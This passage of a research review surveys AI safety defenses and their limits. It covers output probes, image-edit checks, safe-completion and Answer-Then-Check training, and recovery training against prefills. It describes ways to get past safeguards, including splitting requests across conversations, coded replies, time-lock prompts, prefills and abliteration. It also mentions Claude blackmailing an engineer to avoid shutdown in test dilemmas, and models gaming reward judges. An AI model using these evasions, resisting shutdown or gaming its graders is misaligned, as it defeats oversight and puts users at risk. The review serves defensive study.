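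Replacing the lightweight classifier with a probe on the protected model's hidden states, like the one in Kwon's experiments, saved more computation. The model already computes those states while writing its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion. In the trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the careful classifier, and the final decision combined both scores. The two tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

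Training a probe to check unfinished text raises a difficulty. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words, after which one turns harmful. If each token in the training data carries the label of the whole exchange, the shared beginning is harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and the probe learns to give it a score of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token t by

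wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it pays little penalty for treating a harmless beginning as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, as it should, because one alarm stops the whole reply. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

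The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An overall refusal rate can hide this because chemists and biologists make up only a small part of the traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a two-stage check for biology, but its first stage only determines whether the content concerns biology.

### Predicting an edited picture

OpenAI's current image system checks the request, the text and upload together, and the finished picture. Image edits require checking the upload and the instruction together, but a system can do this without judging the resulting image.

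Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their test pairs of pictures and instructions. Unsafe pictures with neutral instructions averaged a risk score of 0.195, compared with 0.113 for safe pictures with harmful instructions. Gemini and GPT Image blocked the second group far more often, so their decisions did not follow these combined scores. The tool also scored unsafe pictures slightly higher with harm-reducing instructions (0.219) than with neutral ones, even though a request to blur the violence should lead to a safer picture than a request to brighten it. The tool apparently measures how much risky material the request contains, not what the edit would do.

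Hou and colleagues' defense uses the vision-language model already inside the open-weight editor Qwen-Image-Edit. Before the editor draws anything, this model reviews the user's picture and text and predicts whether the edited image will be acceptable. The check reuses computation that the editor needs anyway, so it adds little processing and needs no new training.

On their own test, in which the picture itself conveys the harmful request, the defense reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 66.9%. The share of requests that led to valid and highly harmful edits fell from 90.3% to 61.7%. With the defense, the editor rejected slightly more requests than OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, but GPT Image 1.5 produced fewer highly harmful edits.

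Success rates ranged from 8.1% to 100% across categories. The rate fell to 28.3% for tampering with copyright marks, but only to 71.8% for sexual images. Hou and colleagues think the defense works because it turns a request in a picture back into a question in language, where these models have had more safety training. If so, the defense is limited by how well the model interprets the picture. The test contains only harmful requests, so it does not measure how many ordinary edits the defense would refuse.

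### Repairing a picture instead of blocking it

An output check can revise a picture instead of refusing to show it. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that receives a prompt and the picture generated from it, writes an assessment, and either accepts the picture or draws a safer version. It can repeat this for several rounds.

To make SafeEditor's training data, GPT-4o assessed pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and revised the prompts for those it judged unsafe. Stable Diffusion then redrew those pictures. From this data, SafeEditor learned to assess pictures and redraw the unsafe ones.

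On prompts meant to produce harmful pictures, SafeEditor raised the share of safe results from 85.3% to 94.4%, cutting unsafe results by about 60%. Its pictures still matched the prompts almost as well, scoring 32.6 compared with 33.6 before. With PromptGuard, a competing method that changes the prompt before generation, 96.9% of the pictures were safe, but the score for matching the prompt fell to 25.1.

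SafeEditor had a false-alarm rate of 0.13% on a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones that sound dangerous, compared with 10.5% for the output filter LLaVAGuard and 31.4% for another, ImageGuard. But Zhang and colleagues count a false alarm only if SafeEditor still rejects a harmless picture after three rounds of repair. They don't count harmless pictures that it alters needlessly and then accepts, although the user may not get the picture they wanted. The test may also favor SafeEditor because GPT-4o supplied both the judgments in SafeEditor's training data and the test's correct answers.

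All of these pictures came from text prompts. SafeEditor does not receive the original when a user uploads a photograph for editing, so, like any output-only check, it could not tell that the woman in swimwear had been wearing a coat.

### Harm that was already in the upload

An output-only check can also count user-supplied content against the model. If a historian asks for a translation of an extremist pamphlet, the translation will be extremist too. A violent photograph usually remains violent after someone crops it, and perhaps after they blur part of it. An output-only check will tend to block all of these.

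A check that sees both the upload and the output can compare them, so a provider can write a rule about what the model changed instead of what the material is about. Blocking the output still leaves the user with the original, so a refusal does less good than it does when the model creates the harmful material itself.

### Harmless pieces and disguised replies

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no check on a model's replies can guarantee safety. One of their arguments is that a user can assemble a harmful result from harmless pieces. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that mostly have ordinary uses, and a user can request each one in a separate conversation. A check on each exchange would pass all of them, because each is harmless on its own.

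The user has to know how the pieces fit together, though Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model might supply that knowledge too. A provider can look for patterns across an account's conversations, but this requires keeping and analyzing more of what people write, and it is harder if the user spreads the requests over several accounts or companies.

Suppose a check permits some replies and forbids others. A user could give the model a code that turns each forbidden reply into a permitted one, then decode the reply in private. Any permitted reply might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise. If the check must treat a coded reply the same as its plain version, but does not know the user's code, it has to permit everything or forbid everything.

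The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code without mistakes and that the check does not know the code. An exchange check weakens the second assumption, because the user normally has to explain the code somewhere in the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover checks on input, but they argue that input is also hard to judge, because it can contain a program whose effect is clear only when it runs.

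Disguise also makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49.0% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less, and more capable models may handle a complicated code with fewer mistakes.

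Checking a finished program also faces a theoretical limit. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem covers a property such as "locks files without permission" because some programs have it and others don't. As Glukhov and colleagues note, the theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. It also does not rule out a check that is right about most programs or blocks those it cannot judge. Running a program in a sandbox provides evidence only about that run, and the program could behave differently in another.

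Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem, where perfect detection is rarely possible. They recommend established measures such as limiting access and monitoring users. A provider could also restrict the model to a list of approved replies, which would give a guarantee but make the model much less useful.

### What the cryptographic proofs assume

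The proof by Ball and colleagues that some models have no efficient prompt filter depends on a message that takes a fixed amount of work to open. One way to build such a time-lock puzzle uses the calculation

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else must square the number t times in sequence, and extra processors do not help.

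The proof relies on the puzzle and on a filter much faster than the model. It also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internal workings, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message that looks random. Because the proof uses a specially constructed model, it does not show that any existing product has the weakness. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them.

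They also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker, through a shared secret or a public key. These versions need weaker assumptions and defeat any filter that runs in *polynomial time*, the usual standard for a practical algorithm, even if the filter is slower than the model. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it.

Ball and colleagues' result about outputs applies where nobody can easily tell that an answer is harmful. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. In such cases, the result holds even for filters that run longer than the model and for filters that receive the prompt as well as the answer. It is less relevant to a finished piece of ransomware, because they say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize.

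The proofs do not rule out a check that uses the model's internal states, such as Anthropic's probe. If a model has opened a hidden message and is acting on it, its internal states must contain the instruction in some form, but a simple probe might not find it. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so the model itself has to be able to judge harm.

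### Do the results of 2026 change this?

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Neither Glukhov and colleagues nor Ball and colleagues rely on the hypothesis.

An indirect effect is also unlikely. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about

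2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where O hides a constant factor. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is about 0.97. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be only 3% smaller than n. The algorithm also covers only 3-SAT and its close relatives. Other hard problems can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation often adds so many variables that the gain disappears. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best existing method in practice.

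A proof that P = NP would matter much more. It would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also, in theory, easy to solve. A fast enough algorithm would then break cryptography, which the proofs by Ball and colleagues depend on. The arguments by Glukhov and colleagues would still hold, because neither Rice's theorem nor the argument about codes depends on any problem being hard. The question was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow expects no proof either way in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

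A large quantum computer could solve the particular puzzle above by finding the two primes. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, today's machines are too small and make too many errors, though recent results suggest that the danger may come sooner than many scientists predicted. A filter would benefit only if it had access to such a machine.

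Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which they hope quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved that the algorithm cannot work.

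### When nobody runs the check

The more immediate limit for open-weight models is that private users can leave out these checks, just as they can input filters. Someone who runs Qwen's editor privately can skip both the question that Hou and colleagues add before each edit and the classifier check on the finished picture. Any protection then has to be in the model's parameters.

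## How can a model be trained to judge the result and not the request?

Refusal training mostly teaches a model which requests to decline. Since 2025, OpenAI has instead rewarded its models for replies that are both safe and useful, and researchers at ByteDance and Hong Kong Baptist University have trained models to draft a reply and check it before answering. Both methods look better suited to requests to complete a partial program or picture, where the instruction can look harmless and the harm is in the finished work. But most of the evidence for them comes from ordinary text requests.

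### Why refusal training depends on wording

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two questions about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other a little more like a plan. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second.

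Such a request is *dual-use*, meaning the answer has both legitimate and harmful applications. On a dual-use subject such as virology, a developer using refusal training must choose between a model that declines, which turns away students and researchers, and one that answers in full, which will sometimes help an attacker.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI introduced its alternative, *safe-completion training*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage.

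The supervised stage starts with prompts on sensitive subjects. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behavior, that has written rules on which outputs are unsafe. OpenAI adds these rules to the prompt and has a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has access to the rules, removes the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the rules without being given them.

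OpenAI had already trained o1 and o3 this way, under the name *deliberative alignment*, but those models learned only to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training adds a middle option of giving general guidance without the details that would make it dangerous. When the model refuses, it should briefly explain why and suggest an alternative.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own replies, and OpenAI scores each one from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h). A severe violation of the rules gets a safety score of 0, and a mild one gets something in between. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The reward is the product of the two scores:

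r = h × s

With invented scores for three replies to a harmful request, the rewards would be:

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation, but it can make up for a mild one. A full answer with a safety score of 0.7 would earn 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7, more than the safe partial help, so the outcome depends heavily on how strictly the safety model grades borderline replies.

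The formula also affects what a model learns to do when it is unsure. The lowest reward is 0, so a dangerous answer is penalized no more than a useless one. Suppose a full answer has a probability q of being severely harmful and otherwise earns 1.0, while partial help always earns 0.6. The full answer then earns 1 − q on average, so it earns more than partial help whenever q is below 40%. A developer who considers harm much worse than an unnecessary refusal would have to give harmful answers a negative reward or include more harmful cases in the training data.

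*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) scores safety and compliance separately. A safe reply gets a reward of 1.5 if the prompt is harmful but 0.5 if it is sensitive, and complying with a sensitive prompt gets 1.0. This reward depends on the prompts being sorted correctly in advance, and sorting a prompt like "finish this file" would require reading the file.

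The request still matters in OpenAI's method. If a user openly states a harmful aim, the model should refuse, even if the same general information would be acceptable for someone else.

### How it compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a more realistic but less controlled test because these models differ in many other ways. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four replies to each, and had a reasoning model grade the replies.

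| Request | Effect in the controlled pair | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 percentage points safer, more helpful |
| Harmful | Similar safety, much more helpful | 10 percentage points safer, more helpful |

The grader scored helpfulness only for replies it had judged safe, so a higher score on harmful requests does not reflect harmful help. On its scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2, and a concrete, appropriate alternative gets 3. The controlled model gained more than one point on harmful requests, mostly by refusing in a more useful way.

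The unsafe replies that remained were also less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe in one category, openly harmful requests about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor.

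Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%. These results support the method for dual-use questions, but they are not broken down by whether the user supplied a file or picture.

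*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on dual-use requests and found that high-level answers were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions. Such an answer can still explain how something works or where its weak points are. Replies were much safer when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. For half-written ransomware, this would mean helping to detect or remove it rather than describing the missing function in general terms.

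### Drafting an answer and checking it

A harmful purpose that is hard to find in a request may be obvious in the answer. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model first summarizes its intended answer in one to five sentences. It then compares the summary with its safety rules and writes a full answer or a refusal. The user sees only that full answer or refusal.

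Cao and colleagues built a set of about 80,000 examples to teach the method. Most models refuse to write harmful answers, so the researchers used a model without safety training to draft them. Other models summarized the drafts and explained which rule each one broke, or why it broke none. Some prompts disguised harmful requests and others disguised harmless ones in the same ways, so the disguise alone was not a reason to refuse.

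The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safety figures are averages for harmful requests sent plainly and under seven kinds of attack.

| Version | Judged safe by Llama Guard | Judged safe by HarmBench's classifier | Harmless requests answered | Average on mathematics, code and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% | 65.3% | 93.3% | 61.9% |
| Original with an output filter | 78.1% | 87.1% | 92.5% | 61.6% |
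| Answer-Then-Check, supervised training | 90.5% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 59.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 57.6% |

Llama Guard also supplied the safety reward in the reinforcement learning, so the score it gave the trained model could be too favorable, but the HarmBench classifier gave a similar result. Over-refusal also fell, but general ability dropped by a modest two to four points.

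Drafting seems to account for only part of the gain. Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about the rules without drafting an answer first. On two of the attacks, 90.0% of its replies were safe on average, compared with 93.3% for the supervised version of Answer-Then-Check. Training on as few as 500 examples worked about as well as training on the full set, so adding the method to an existing model may take little data.

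The extra reasoning takes time. On a set of mathematics problems, the supervised version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 77 seconds, compared with 58 for the original. On harmful requests, it took 46 seconds and the original took 177, because it wrote short refusals while the original often wrote very long harmful answers.

A variant removes most of the delay by answering ordinary questions directly. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it was about as safe as the full method. But the model has to decide from the request whether a draft is needed, and a request to finish a file may look ordinary. Developers who use this variant with unfinished files would need to test that decision separately.

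A short summary of a program may also omit the part that matters, such as the one line that sends a user's passwords to a stranger. Checking the complete draft would catch more but take longer. For a picture, the equivalent of a summary is a sentence predicting what the edited picture will show. Hou and colleagues' defense for image editors already makes a similar prediction, though without training the model to do so.

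The drafts themselves can be harmful. A hosted service can hide them, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them. Cao and colleagues address this with reinforcement learning that rewards a safe draft as well as a safe final answer.

Later work uses similar ideas. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) has a model check its proposed answer against the rules, then refuse, give a safe completion or comply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals toward an explanation and constructive alternatives without changing the decision to refuse.

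### Training on matched artifacts

To learn to judge results, a model needs examples in which neither the instruction nor the artifact settles the answer by itself. A developer could combine two instructions with two unfinished programs:

| Instruction | Unfinished backup tool | Unfinished ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| "Finish this file" | Produces a working backup tool, so the model should finish it | Produces working ransomware, so the model should decline and offer help with removing it |
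| "Explain what this file does" | Produces a description of a backup tool, so the model should explain it | Produces a description that a defender could use, so the model should explain it without supplying the missing part |

Only one of the four requests leads to a harmful result. A model that learns to refuse "finish this file" will wrongly refuse to complete the backup tool. A model that learns to refuse any file that looks like ransomware will wrongly refuse to explain one to a defender, and a model that refuses nothing will finish the ransomware. To get all four right, the model must consider the instruction and the file together.

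The label should apply to the completed program, because the missing function alone might be identical in both files. The developer should insert the function into the file before scoring it. The judge also needs the original file, so it does not penalize an explanation for quoting harmful code the user already had.

A model should pass only if it gets all four cases right. One that gets three right scores 75% on average, but it may just be finishing every file. Uppaal and colleagues score models this way on 115 sets of text requests, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a harmful version of the same task. GPT-5.4 and the much older Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions more often. Some of the tasks ask the model to summarize, translate or reformat content the user supplies, though the harmful part is usually in how the user describes the purpose.

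Researchers have tested parts of this design on pictures, mostly with models that answer questions about them. *SafeGRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on examples with separate safety labels for the text and the picture. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trains a judge to label only the model's response, with the picture and the request as context, which is close to what is needed for judging matched artifacts.

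*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* trains a model to notice danger in a picture when the question is harmless. In one case, the original model recognized a firearm in the picture but still suggested how to swap its parts, while the trained model refused. In another, the user asked how to communicate under pressure, with a picture of a woman pointing a gun at a man. The trained model refused this too, although advice on calming an armed person could save a life. A label on the result would have been better here than a reaction to the picture.

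For code, the closest example is PurpCode, whose training scored the finished answer. For picture edits, Yang and colleagues' test pairs the same instructions with both safe and unsafe pictures, but using it for this kind of training would require labels on the edited pictures. None of these projects trains a model on matched sets of unfinished programs or of photographs to edit, so the full design is only a proposal for those uses.

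### When the judge is wrong

A model trained this way can be only as careful as the judge that scores it. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a judge makes mistakes. Its main judge was Jev, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability p that a reply is harmful. The reward on harmful prompts was 1 − p.

Before training, Jev classified 30 of 267 replies that people had labeled harmful as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a harmless reply with that much confidence. Two other classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, each missed about half of the same 30 replies. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of them. Adding a second judge therefore helps less than its overall accuracy suggests.

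Training with the flawed judge still made models much safer. With an additional reward for helpfulness on other prompts, it reduced the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. According to a separate classifier, the harm that Jev confidently missed became rarer in all 11 training runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. But in most of those runs it declined more slowly than the harm Jev caught, so it made up a growing share of the harm that remained.

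When Lee and colleagues rounded the reward to 1 or 0, confidently missed harm increased in both runs they tried. One possible reason is that rounding gives a reply with a 49% probability of harm the same reward as one with a 1% probability, so training does not push the model further from the boundary. The result favors a graded safety score like OpenAI's, although a very helpful answer can then make up for a mild violation.

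A stronger judge may not find the remaining errors. Human reviewers found ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed late in training. Lee and colleagues tried other language models, including leading ones, and these caught at most one of the ten. When a model is asked to complete a partial artifact such as code, a judge that cannot recognize harm in the finished code would reward the model for writing it. If the developer then tested the model with the same judge, the harmful code would pass. People therefore need to check some of the outputs that the judge passes, as well as those it flags.

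Models can also learn habits that score well with a judge without helping the user. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for several such habits, including short stock refusals, generic answers and replies that look safe but ignore the task. PurpCode had a similar habit of writing no code. Including harmless artifacts in the training set helps prevent this, provided the judge checks whether the finished program works.

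### Facts that the judge does not have

When whether an edit is harmful depends on consent, two training examples can have identical inputs but opposite labels. From such examples, the model can learn at most how common consent is.

Suppose three-quarters of the people who ask to be shown in swimwear upload pictures of themselves, and the rest upload pictures of someone who hasn't consented. Under r = h × s, making the edit would earn 0.75 on average and safe partial help would earn 0.6, so training would favor making the edit for everyone. The developer could instead label all such edits unsafe unless the service has separate evidence of consent. Training could then make the model follow that default more reliably.

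Partial help is more useful with vulnerable code. A model that cannot tell whether the user has permission can still fix the flaw without providing a working attack. An intruder could learn something from the fix, but less than from a working attack.

### How far the training carries over

A model could pass every test on backup tools and ransomware and still fail on a forged contract. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a different area of safety. It studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude, acting on its own, could do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

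Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because the developer loses a way to detect the problem without having solved much of it.

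Examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked better. The model reached the same low rate of misbehavior on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it also did better on an audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, since the rate of misbehavior was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles.

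Researchers also trace the original problem to a narrow training set. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness examples were conversations without tools, and the training carried over poorly to tasks where the model used tools. Adding tool descriptions to the examples gave a small but significant improvement, even though the tasks didn't require the tools. A similar gap may explain why models that learn to refuse in conversation still complete harmful code.

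These experiments concern a model's own misconduct, not users who want harmful help, so they don't measure how well training on artifacts would generalize. Kutasov and colleagues also think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular attack. Partial artifacts are probably a broader problem, since the same weakness appears in pictures, code and documents. A developer could check whether the training generalizes by training on some kinds of artifact and testing on others, such as documents.

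Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if their documents differed. Documents explaining why the finished result matters might therefore help a model learn more from matched artifacts, although the researchers did not test this.

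OpenAI gives a related reason for revising its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. As models become more capable and take more consequential actions, it wants them to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use good judgment where the instructions don't cover a situation. One of the revised document's five organizing values is minimizing harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

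This reasoning applies to much more than misuse, and OpenAI also warns against models that substitute their own judgment for the user's. The revision describes a goal that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect", according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The company is testing new training methods but has not yet shared the results.

Mowshowitz objects that many of the document's new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answers. Matched artifacts would make harder examples, since the obvious clue, whether a bland instruction or an alarming file, sometimes points to the wrong answer.

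## How can a model be trained to stop after a harmful beginning?

A model that judges requests well may still continue harmful text that someone else has begun, because ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. *Recovery training* starts the model partway through harmful replies and teaches it to stop and refuse.

### Training on replies that have already begun

Qi and colleagues described the method in 2024. Each of their training examples has three parts: a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r. Ordinary refusal training raises P(r | x), the probability of refusing at once. Recovery training also raises the probability of refusing after the first k tokens of the harmful reply. The objective is to minimize

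L = −α E[log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] − (1 − α) E[log P(y′ | x′)]

where E is the average over the training examples, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the answer the model gave to it before this training. The first term is large when a refusal is unlikely after the harmful beginning. The second is large when the model drifts from its old answers to harmless requests. The weight α, which Qi and colleagues set to 0.2, balances the two. They set k to zero half the time and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100, so the model could not learn to refuse at one fixed position. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to write them.

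The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless instructions. This cut the success rate of five-token prefills from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of 40-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%. General quality fell slightly, with the trained model winning 49.5% of automatic comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

The training also halved the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the request, from 36.5% to 18.4%. This attack works by making the model open with agreement, which leaves it in much the same position as a prefill does, so the drop may not mean that the model had learned something broader about harm.

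### Discarding what the model has written

If a model refuses partway through a reply, the user can still read the harmful beginning. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a reset token when a reply turned unsafe. The software then removes everything up to that token from the reply, so the user receives only what follows. The model can still draw on the removed text while it writes the replacement.

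The supervised stage resembles recovery training, with the reset token placed before the safe reply. A safety classifier chose where to cut each harmful reply, so that the part kept gave the model something harmful to react to. After this stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the test prompts. A second stage taught the model to prefer resetting to a safe reply over finishing a harmful one, and finishing a safe reply over resetting to a harmful one.

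After both stages of training, Llama-3-8B reset on 49.9% of the test prompts and gave unsafe replies to 1.5%. A model trained in the same two stages but without resets gave unsafe replies to 5.2%. The starting rate was 6.1%, according to the abstract.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resets were unnecessary. On these safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system delivered about 12% less useful text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on other kinds of task.

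That adjustment is also a weakness, because at its strongest setting it doubled the rate of unsafe replies. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can block the token altogether or read the text that the software was supposed to delete.

A complete reset is also wasteful when only one sentence in a several-page reply is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model go back to any point and replace only what follows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then how far to go back. The same paper found that training on the earlier method's examples made a model's general answers significantly worse. Going back partway suits a long document with one bad passage, but it is less useful for half-written ransomware, because replacing one passage would not make the program acceptable.

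### What newer methods change

Methods from October 2025 onward intervene in different places. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, train a model to behave after a prefill as it would have behaved without one. They first record the original model's probabilities p for the first token of its reply. They then add the prefill and train the model to give similar probabilities at every position along it, minimizing

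L = (1/m) Σₜ D(p ∥ qₜ)

where qₜ is the trained model's prediction at position t, m is the number of positions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model would have begun with a refusal, the trained one learns to begin a refusal at any point in the prefill.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) try to give the model several independent ways to refuse. They find a direction in the hidden state that controls refusal, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times, each time removing all the directions found so far. The training includes no prefills.

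*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly defends against abliteration, which edits a model's parameters to remove refusal. An attacker finds the direction to remove by comparing the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. INSEP makes the two sets of hidden states overlap along that direction while preserving the model's replies. It also includes a recovery-training term that uses 86 affirmative openings.

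The other two methods act while the model runs, without changing its parameters. *Any-Depth Alignment* reinserts the label that opens the assistant's turn, which prompts the model to reassess what it has written. One version, ADA-RK, needs no extra training, and the other, ADA-LP, learns from labelled safety data. J-Anchor, by Yang, Zhao and Li, records the signals of harm and refusal just before the prefill. If either is strong enough, J-Anchor restores the refusal signal whenever it fades.

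| Method | Harmful beginnings in training | Beginnings in the test | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, one model | 1 to 100 tokens | 5 to 40 tokens | 42% to 57% success | 3% to 5% |
| Fail-Closed Alignment, five models | None | 5 to 25 tokens | 49.6% average success | 21.7% |
| Consistency training, two models | 23 kinds of prefill | 50 request–prefill pairs from another collection | 36 and 52 points of added compliance | 0 |
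| INSEP, eight models | 86 affirmative openings | Other affirmative openings | 0.339 average harm score | 0.036 |
| Any-Depth Alignment, three models | None for ADA-RK | 500 tokens | 83% to 94% success | 0% to 14.5% |
| J-Anchor, three models | None | 500 tokens | 83% to 94% success | 0% to 2.5% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because Yang, Zhao and Li ran both defenses on the same models and requests. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, J-Anchor still let 11.5% of the long prefills through on one set of requests.

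The recovery term accounts for only part of INSEP's reduction in harm. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score under prefills was 0.101 with no defense, 0.062 with INSEP without the recovery term, and 0.022 with the full method.

### What the compliance difference measures

Gautam and colleagues report how much a prefill adds to a model's willingness to help:

compliance difference = P(comply | x, prefill) − P(comply | x)

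If a model complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests when it writes its own opening and 62 when it receives a prefill, the difference is 52 percentage points, the same as for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B in their test. Subtracting the first rate avoids crediting the prefill with compliance that would have happened anyway.

But an unsafe model can also have a difference of zero, for example if it complies with 40 of the 100 requests either way. A model that already complies with 83 can score at most 17 points, however vulnerable it is. Readers therefore need both rates, not just the difference.

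Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prefilled prompt as it would without the prefill. If the original model would have complied with a harmful request anyway, the method teaches it to keep complying. Gautam and colleagues add some ordinary refusal examples to guard against this.

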